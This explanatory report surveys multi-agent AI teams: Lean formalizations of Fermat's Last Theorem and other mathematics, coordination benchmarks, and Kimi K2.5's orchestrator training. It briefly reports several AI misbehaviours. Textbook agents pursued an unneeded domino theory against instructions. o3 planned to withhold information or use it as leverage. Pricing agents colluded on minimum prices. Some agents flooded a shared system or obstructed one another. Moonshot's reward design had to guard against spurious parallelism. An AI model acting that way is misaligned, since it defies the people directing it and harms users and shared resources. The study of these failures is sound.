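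Agents can even use a lemma before anyone has proved it. Suppose that theorem $T$ follows from lemmas $A$, $B$ and $C$. One agent can prove

$$(A \land B \land C) \Rightarrow T$$

while three others work on the lemmas. The chain of logic is as long as before, but only the statements have to come in order, and the proofs can be written side by side. Han describes FormaTheoria, a system from a group based at Tsinghua University, which built a network of 30,298 mathematical declarations with chains of dependencies up to 458 layers deep. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of that size is possible only if at least 76 percent of the work can run in parallel.

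Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found only about 43 percent of proved statements faithful to their source. This matters less when a project has a single goal, because if people have checked the final statement and the definitions it uses, a misstated intermediate lemma can waste effort but can't make the result wrong. Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a flaw its developers have since fixed.

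### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of other research. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million.

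In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formalization that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents produced about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much code as Mathlib, the community library that the proof builds on. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The output would have cost about $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs of cheating. He inspected the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs and found that they only defined a convenient shortcut.

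The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University and elsewhere.

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after publication. An agent facing a hard theorem can submit a *proof-sketch*, which proves the theorem from lemmas that haven't been proved yet. Any other agent can then try to prove those lemmas. The statements form a *dependency graph* that links each theorem to the lemmas its proof uses. Once agents have proved everything a theorem depends on, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

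Agents can also submit disproofs. In a smaller project on the platform, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that left out a boundary case, and a second agent proved the lemma false. The first agent corrected the statement, and the new version completed that branch of the proof.

With the graph, no agent has to remember the whole project. An agent that starts with an empty context can look up which statements are open, pick one, and read only that statement and its definitions. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing result instead of proving it again. Separate files save computing time because Lean doesn't have to recheck everything that depends on a lemma when an agent edits its proof.

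The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents repeatedly changed their shared plan. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim. On the fourth, an agent checked a lemma that a teammate had expected to take days and found that the general version depended on a theorem that the plan estimated would take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important result by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that evening. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

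The agents revised a common plan and kept working towards the same goal, which is good evidence of strategic coherence. It calls for some caution, because Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts of its reasoning and Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematics in them.

People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. During the run they offered encouragement and occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents had a published proof to follow, a simplified account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and they adapted 106 files from earlier projects by mathematicians. Buzzard judged that the formalization adds nothing to the mathematics but shows that formalizing modern research on the fly is now within reach.

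The second attempt also had a new harness and a head start, so the evidence doesn't support The Next Web's claim that the platform alone turned failure into success. Code from the failed attempts makes up about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. Teams made those failed attempts, which suggests that a team without a good record of its work gets lost. The failures don't show how far one agent with the same graph could get, though DAPLab, the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, says a proof of this size is too large for any single agent.

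### A thousand agents and a database

Two months later, Anthropic tested whether a team could work without Prove2Me or a researcher setting priorities. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. They formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens the earlier effort had used. Their proof was about 1.9 million lines, a seventh the length of the earlier one.

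Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access, so it could not download the September proof. An earlier setup ran all the agents on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents shared a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. A database can handle many simultaneous changes, which avoids the waiting that a single locked file caused in Cursor's first team. The lead's prompt contained instructions to split the problem and assign the parts, but no method for doing so. The harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, with encouragement to continue.

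So a general-purpose database, with a newer model, was enough to replace the specialized platform. But the agents in November started with much more of the mathematical plan. Anthropic gave them 60 statements (the theorem and 59 milestones toward it), a one-sentence sketch of the proof, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 lemmas already proved in September. In the earlier run, the agents wrote nearly all the statements themselves.

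The supplied plan was still coarse. The team wrote about 31,000 lines per statement on average, so the agents had to work out most of the smaller steps, but they did not have to choose the milestones or check that these fitted together. The November run is therefore strong evidence that agents can organize a very large amount of work themselves, but weaker evidence than the September run that they can design the plan.

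The two runs also can't show how much the extra agents helped. The November team finished about nine times as fast with perhaps 10 to 40 times as many agents, but it used a different model and started from a different point.

### A textbook with wrong definitions

An earlier project shows more clearly what a proof checker can't do for a team. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude 4.5 Opus formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages. About 30,000 agents each worked on it briefly over a week. *Sketchers* translated definitions and theorems into Lean, *provers* filled in the proofs, and *reviewers* checked each change before it entered the shared code. The resulting 130,000 lines cover all 340 main definitions and theorems, and the project cost an estimated $100,000.

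Only about 12 percent of the agents had a change accepted into the final code. Nearly half ended without proposing one, and another 16 percent proposed none because other unfinished work blocked them. Technical failures and restarts cut off about a fifth of the agents, and those agents accounted for roughly half of all the text read. Every change had to pass through a single queue, and many changes no longer fitted the shared code when their turn came.

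The most serious failures of coherence involved definitions. Agents defined one simple object three times in different chapters, but the versions were equivalent, so this only caused extra work. For a more complicated object, a way of rearranging numbers in a table, agents wrote two definitions that disagreed with each other and were both wrong. Provers kept proving the lemmas that happened to hold for a wrong definition, so part of the project was about the wrong object even though every accepted proof was valid by Lean's rules. When a lemma failed, provers recorded counterexamples, but none of them traced the failure to the definition.

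Agents also worked on things the project didn't need. The textbook mentions a formula for the number of ways to cover a board with dominoes, without proving it. Once translated into Lean, the formula looked like an ordinary gap, so agents began developing a whole theory to prove it, against their instructions. When Gloeckle and colleagues required more detailed reports on unfinished work, some agents became what the researchers call "LLM bureaucrats", documenting why a distant problem kept them from making progress. Under looser rules, agents took more initiative but also duplicated more code.

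The researchers changed prompts, roles and review rules a few times during the run. They also paused it to have separate agents write thorough reports on the remaining work, and the team used those reports when it resumed. The researchers suggested that a dependency graph would make such a system more efficient. Prove2Me has one, along with fixed milestone statements that stop agents from formalizing the same lemma in incompatible ways.

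Chen and colleagues report that six agents, paid for with two consumer subscriptions, used Prove2Me to write 151,000 lines of code formalizing another textbook in 13 days, slightly more than the 30,000 agents wrote. The six agents also ran newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform with their data. Still, the comparison shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to how much a team can do.

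### The longest proof

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a complete formalization. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

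This project had more human direction than either Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors and shows a blueprint that the agents received at the start. The project also tested the plan harder, because the team found a mistake in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. The theorem itself is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and the team reached it by another route. That took more than copying the sources, but because so many mathematicians and engineers were involved, it is evidence about the whole group of people and agents, not just the agents.

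| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Main help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | dozens | 11 days | 13 million | published proof, occasional priorities |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million | 60 statements, definitions, 47 lemmas |
| Textbook | 30,000 in total | 1 week | 130,000 | textbook, repairs to the harness |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | published proofs, blueprint, direction by staff |

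### What a single agent might have done

The larger projects produced far more output than one context can hold. The September run's 6 billion tokens would fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. The pieces also had to fit together, since Lean would have rejected the final theorem if any lemma behind it had been missing. In this respect the projects are stronger evidence than the C compiler, which could contain undetected faults in parts that no test covered.

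These projects still provide little evidence of how far ahead a team of agents can plan, because a dependency graph splits one long argument into thousands of tasks that an agent can start without knowing the project's history. The hardest part of such a project is choosing the statements to prove, and published proofs had largely settled that. Apart from occasional mistakes in those proofs, the agents could also rely on the lemmas being true and leading to the goal.

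None of these projects compares its team with a single agent on an equal budget. If all 1,000 agents in November were busy throughout, their work added up to over three years of agent time, so repeating the full project with a single agent would hardly be practical. Testing a single agent on one milestone would be more realistic, since that would take about 20 days on average. The closest existing case is a 2026 project by Josef Urban, which Gloeckle and colleagues describe. A single coding agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, as much as the textbook team wrote in one week. Urban's material was easier, so the comparison isn't fair, but his project shows that a team isn't always needed to produce that much.

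These results show what many copies of a strong model can do with a good plan. Claude 4.5 Opus was already a capable programmer, and the Fermat teams ran models near the frontier. The results therefore also don't test whether many copies of a weak model could make up for its lack of ability.

### Theorems without a published proof

A team that proves something new has no complete proof to divide among its agents. It has to choose its own lemmas, and Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it helps reach the goal. The agents that set out to prove the domino formula could have kept producing valid mathematics indefinitely without contributing to the textbook.

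Recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, produced new mathematics without a complete published argument to follow. Anthropic contrasts this with its own formalization of a known proof. The Riemann work would be evidence that teamwork makes agents more capable only if several agents had found the argument together.

A proof checked in Lean can't show who came up with the argument, because Lean checks only whether the proof is correct. An account of how the result was found may also come well after the proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes recent papers on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that used Lean code to claim a theorem before a readable explanation existed.

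Even if a team of agents discovered a new proof, a single agent might have found it too. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes parts of a new proof while looking for the rest, apparently to test its hypotheses. A single agent can do this, and can save the lemmas it proves for later sessions. To attribute the discovery to teamwork, researchers would have to give one agent the same model, proof checker, guidance and number of tokens as the team, and see whether it failed to find the proof.

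## Agents that must share work and information

The agents that formalized mathematics could rely on any statement that Lean had accepted, without knowing who had proved it or how. Most joint work has no such check, so agents have to learn from one another what each is doing and knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of Claude agents that had to do this with very little structure.

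### A joint search for software flaws

In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that were each assigned one section of code and had no contact with one another.

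With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). But the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search, and agents working alone could be given that freedom too.

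Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The group's members built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to beat uncoordinated searching in the future, but the experiment can't show how much it added, because no independent agents searched the whole code on the same budget. The choice of model also mattered, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

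A search like this suits a group of agents because they don't build on one another's results, so if one agent overlooks a flaw, it doesn't harm the others' work.

### Up to eighty agents build a game

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tried five models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

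All the games were bad. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games and says the models still need a lot of human direction. The instructions made little difference to the results, but the models coordinated in very different ways.

The researchers measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version of the game. They also measured *code sharing*, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote a quarter of one file and edited no others would score 0.75.

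| Models | Proposed changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few, and fewer in larger groups | agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very low |
| Sonnet 5 | most | relatively high |

In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes and Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by working almost entirely in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

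This experiment bears more directly on strategic coherence than the earlier ones, because the agents had to agree on a plan and keep their parts consistent with it. The groups running the older models plainly failed. Those that kept to separate files are harder to judge. Agents that never touch one another's work have few chances to notice that it doesn't fit, though separate files can still serve one plan. A high merge rate is only a minimum requirement for coherence, since changes can merge without trouble and still contradict each other, like the theatre's prices in pence and pounds. Sonnet 5's games were also poor, but no single agent built the same game for comparison, so it's unclear how much of that was due to bad coordination.

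Appointing a chief executive made little difference here, but Cursor's teams improved greatly when Lin reorganized them. One likely reason is that Anthropic changed only the instructions, while Lin changed the harness. Cursor's agents also had a manual for the finished product.

### Two programmers who can only talk

Researchers were cataloguing such breakdowns well before these models existed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of teams built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 into 14 kinds, grouped under faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. They based the list on 150 of the more than 1,600 transcripts they collected. The list can't show how much a team loses by dividing the work, because measuring that requires a comparison with one agent doing the same job.

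*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) compares pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features to add to the same code. In one task, one agent makes images editable and the other adds a backup function to the same process. In a pair, each agent knows only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. The benchmark then merges both copies and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed 25 percent of the time, about half as often as a single agent that added both features.

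The researchers also tried larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Two agents succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, three 46.5 percent and four 30.0 percent. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent brings a feature that also has to work. If every agent succeeded independently at the rate the pairs imply, the chance for $n$ agents would be

$$0.686^{\,n/2},$$

or 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. If failures instead arose between pairs of agents, the exponent would be the number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$, which gives 32 and 10 percent. The measured rates lie between these two predictions, so larger groups did worse than the extra features alone would explain.

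Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced conflicting edits, but they did not significantly raise the agents' success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, conflicts occurred in 29 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent otherwise. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines perfectly but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

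The researchers also read 50 failed attempts. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26 percent the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that its partner's plan would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway.

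The experiment made teamwork harder than usual because neither agent could see its partner's code or test the merged version, so each had to trust the other's promises. Carlini's agents, but not these, could test their changes together with everyone else's. The Stanford result therefore applies to agents that can only talk to each other, and a harness that let them test the merged code might recover some of the loss.

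### Facts that nobody mentions

Agents can also fail when they only have to reach a decision together. In a *hidden-profile* task, which psychologists devised to study human groups, the facts that everyone knows favor a wrong option, but each member also knows a fact that the others don't, and together these unshared facts point to the right option. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, who discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. It ran 400 discussions per model.

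Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get three or four votes 31 percent of the time, so for most models the discussion helped little or not at all.

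*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found the same pattern in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. In one of its benchmark's 65 tasks, the agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across all the tasks, groups were right 30.1 percent of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time.

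The researchers then changed how the groups talked, using 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed procedure | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Under the fixed procedure, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summed up the evidence and voted. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. These 18 tasks may exaggerate the gains, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent in free discussion on the full benchmark. Even so, the last row shows that the agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed because they didn't share them.

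General advice worked less well. On three tasks where GPT-4.1 groups scored 23 percent, telling the agents that others might know different things raised the score to 37 percent, and asking them to share everything raised it to 47 percent. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised it to 49 percent, but the same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 89 to 31 percent. Discussion helped less in larger groups, adding 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes.

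### How agreement can hide information

Even perfectly rational agents can miss a decisive fact if they exchange only their conclusions. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this with a small puzzle. There are three hidden numbers, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

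$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Suppose that $b_1 = +1$, $b_2 = -1$ and $b_3 = +1$. Then $p$ is 0.45 and the better answer is "no". Alice doesn't know $b_2$, so the last two terms average out to zero for her. She puts the probability at 0.70 and says "yes". Bob concludes that $b_1$ is $+1$, works out a probability of 0.55, and also says "yes". If $b_2$ had been $+1$, he would have worked out 0.85 and still said "yes". Alice therefore learns nothing from his answer, and they settle on the wrong answer however long they talk. If Bob had said "55 percent", Alice could have worked out that $b_2$ is $-1$ and changed her mind. Exchanging only answers leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

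This works only if the probabilities match how often such estimates turn out to be right. When Shi and colleagues asked language models to state probabilities while solving mazes in pairs, the probabilities were often no more useful than a proposed next move alone. All the models they tested performed better after a separate program corrected the probabilities.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) introduced the maze task in *The Collaboration Gap* and tested 32 models on it. Two copies of a model each receive a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the squares hidden, and they must agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, even when the model working alone also had to combine two half-hidden maps. The drop was especially large for *distilled* models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

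Many pairs went wrong before their first move in the maze. In one, the first agent wrote positions as row and column without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. OpenAI's o3 usually avoided this by opening with a full description of its coordinates and starting point. When o3 worked with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two copies of a weaker model that then continued without it. o3 had seen only half the map at that point, so it couldn't have given them the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less, partly because it tended to adopt the weaker model's way of describing the maze.

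### Copies that all choose the same thing

Copies of one model can coordinate easily when they all need to make the same choice, but dividing up work requires them to make different ones. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop", so the group used at most 13 different names. By comparison, 30 agents each picking one of 30 tasks at random would cover about 19 of them.

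The similarity extends beyond names to the projects agents choose. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have shared what they learned, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another test, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. The correlated errors that weaken a vote can therefore also exhaust a shared resource, because every copy tries to use it at once. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since their contexts will differ.

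Coordination can also be easier when agents are alike. In a pricing game, three to eight agents competed to sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public board. The agents could all do the same thing, whereas the members of a software team must do different things.

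Larger groups of copies can become more predictable still. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated a game in which randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. The agents gain points if their words match, lose points if they don't, and remember their last five encounters. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then ran the game using those probabilities. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the same word won 60 percent of the time in groups of 3, 72 percent in groups of 10, 98 percent in groups of 100 and every time in groups of 1,000.

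For one pair of words, single copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 tended to prefer one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Neither word is correct in this game, so it measures agreement rather than accuracy. But the result shows that the choice of a single copy or a small group does not reliably predict a large group's choice.

### Unable to cooperate, or not trained to

Models might fail at teamwork because they can't keep track of what their partners know and intend, or they might be able to but rarely try because they are trained mostly to follow a user's instructions. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a game to distinguish these explanations. Ten copies of a model hold different pieces of information and need one another's pieces to complete tasks. A public list shows who has what. An agent loses nothing by sharing, and every agent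 has instructions to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that asks for what it needs, sends what others request and submits finished tasks completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the harness makes all the requests, a low score suggests the agents aren't sharing. If the harness answers all the requests, a low score means the agents aren't asking for the right pieces or handing in finished work. The table gives scores as a percentage of the simple program's total.

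| Model | Ordinary game | Harness makes requests | Harness answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse in the ordinary game than the company's weaker o3-mini. It clearly understood the task, since it scored 95 percent when the harness answered its requests. Its private reasoning also suggests that it was unwilling to share. In 39 percent of its notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. A small bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum.

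Yadav and colleagues also count o3-mini among the models that withhold information, but the evidence for this is weaker, since it answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game. Its score fell only when the harness made the requests automatically, so the large number of requests may itself have disrupted it. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly even when the harness answered every request, so they had a different problem. General ability and success in the game were almost unrelated across the eight models tested, but eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

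When a task mainly requires agents to pass on facts, the evidence suggests that they fail for lack of training. Agents that had failed in free discussion did well under a fixed procedure, and weak copies solved more mazes after one good opening message, though neither change made the model itself more capable. Anthropic likewise concludes that its models understand in the abstract that a consensus can be wrong, but tend not to act on this unless prompted. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals, they obstructed one another's work.

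Writing software together seems to demand more ability. An agent has to foresee how its changes will interact with code it hasn't seen, and no simple procedure does that for it. In the Stanford experiment, better prompts helped only marginally. The researchers still think the problem is solvable and recommend training that rewards coordination.

Differences between model generations fit both explanations. Mythos 5 did far better than earlier models on hidden profiles and, in a separate test, was better at working out which of four sources was lying. That could reflect greater general ability. But Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate when combining shared files, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 did not, even though Sonnet is a cheaper line of models. General ability therefore can't explain all the differences. Because new generations usually differ in both ability and training, a cleaner test would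 be to train some copies of one model on cooperative tasks and others on the same amount of solo work, and compare how well each kind works in a team.

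## Models trained to direct copies of themselves

In most of the teams described so far, people decided how the agents would work together and wrote the rules into the prompts or the harness. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives Anthropic's research system as an example. The system's prompts defined roles, such as a search subagent and a citations subagent, and specified how many subagents the lead agent should start. A model can also learn to make these decisions through reinforcement learning, which rewards it when its way of dividing up a task succeeds.

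Epoch AI expected models to learn to coordinate subagents through training, replacing coordination through prompts written by people. People used to get better answers from GPT-4 by adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt, which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. Epoch thought the same would happen with orchestration, because developers would spend some of their growing computing power on training models to do it. An agent that has seen the task can also choose its subagents better than someone who wrote a prompt in advance. In August 2025, Epoch said major announcements of such training would not be surprising within a year or two. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made such an announcement five months later.

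### Training the orchestrator and freezing the subagents

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters and a mode called Agent Swarm. In this mode, an orchestrator has the usual tools for searching the web and running code, plus two for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and role that the orchestrator writes. The other gives a subagent a task and returns a single message when the work is done. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the example of finding the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niche subjects. The orchestrator first worked out what each subject covered, then created 100 subagents to search at the same time.

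Moonshot calls its training method *parallel-agent reinforcement learning*. Training changes only the orchestrator's weights. The subagents run from fixed checkpoints (saved earlier versions of the model).

Training an orchestrator and its subagents together makes it hard to assign credit. Suppose an orchestrator and ten subagents get a question wrong. The orchestrator may have divided the question badly, or one subagent may have misread a web page while the other nine did good work. Penalizing all eleven would discourage what the nine did well. Each agent would also be learning to work with partners whose behavior was changing.

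Because the subagents are frozen, training treats their replies as input to the orchestrator, like a page of search results. The orchestrator makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the average. If two attempts out of four succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.5. Training then makes everything the orchestrator wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in the other two less likely. A subagent's luck can decide a single attempt, but over many attempts the luck averages out, leaving the effect of the orchestrator's choices. The method doesn't identify which of those choices helped.

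Success alone turned out to be a poor teacher, because an orchestrator can settle into doing everything itself and never find out what delegation could achieve. Moonshot calls this *serial collapse*. It therefore added two temporary bonuses to the reward:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term measures how well the system did the task. The first is a bonus for starting subagents, which matters most on tasks that the orchestrator fails with or without them. Suppose every attempt at a hard question fails. Without the bonus, all attempts get the same reward and the orchestrator learns nothing from them. With it, the attempts that used subagents get above-average rewards, so the orchestrator delegates more often and may eventually find a way to divide the task that works.

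But a bonus for starting subagents can also train the orchestrator to start many of them for no purpose, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The middle term counters this by rewarding the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot lowered $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, until the reward depended only on the result.

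### Counting only the slowest subagent

Moonshot also limited how many steps an attempt could take, but it didn't count them all. It divided each attempt into stages. In stage $t$ the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and may start a group of subagents, of which the $i$th takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. The number of *critical steps* is

$$\sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

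Only the slowest subagent in each group adds to the count of critical steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents that need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the system takes 78 in total. Splitting the 40-step job between two subagents that take 20 steps each lowers the count to 21, while splitting the 10-step job leaves it at 41.

This measure rewards an even division of the work and penalizes delay. It does little to discourage waste, because a pointless ten-step subtask that runs in parallel with a forty-step one adds no critical steps. Moonshot's general reinforcement learning also rewards models for using fewer tokens, which could limit this waste if it counts the subagents' tokens too. Users pay for the extra work in any case. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* warns that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary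 agent tasks.

The training tasks favored delegation as well. Moonshot wrote tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts didn't include instructions to use subagents. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but because the tasks were hard for a single agent to finish, this isn't evidence that delegation helps in general.

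People also still gave the orchestrator advice about when to use subagents. The description of its assignment tool includes an instruction to launch several agents at once "whenever possible". In the report's showcase example, K2.5 analyzed 24 hours of video from a computer game, using one subagent for each of 32 files. Its reasoning shows that it used parallel subagents because an instruction file called for them on any video of 25 megabytes or more.

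### What the swarm added

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp involves finding obscure facts on the web. WideSearch involves compiling long lists of facts, and its score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of all correct items that the agent found. Moonshot's own test includes jobs such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words.

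| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

Moonshot's headline figure is a gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp. But Moonshot counted a question as failed when the single agent's search outgrew its context window of 256,000 tokens. The middle column shows the same model with a crude remedy: deleting the accumulated history once it passes a set length. That alone recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points. Moonshot used no such remedy for the single agent on WideSearch, and apparently none on its own test, so those gains may also come largely from the single agent running out of context.

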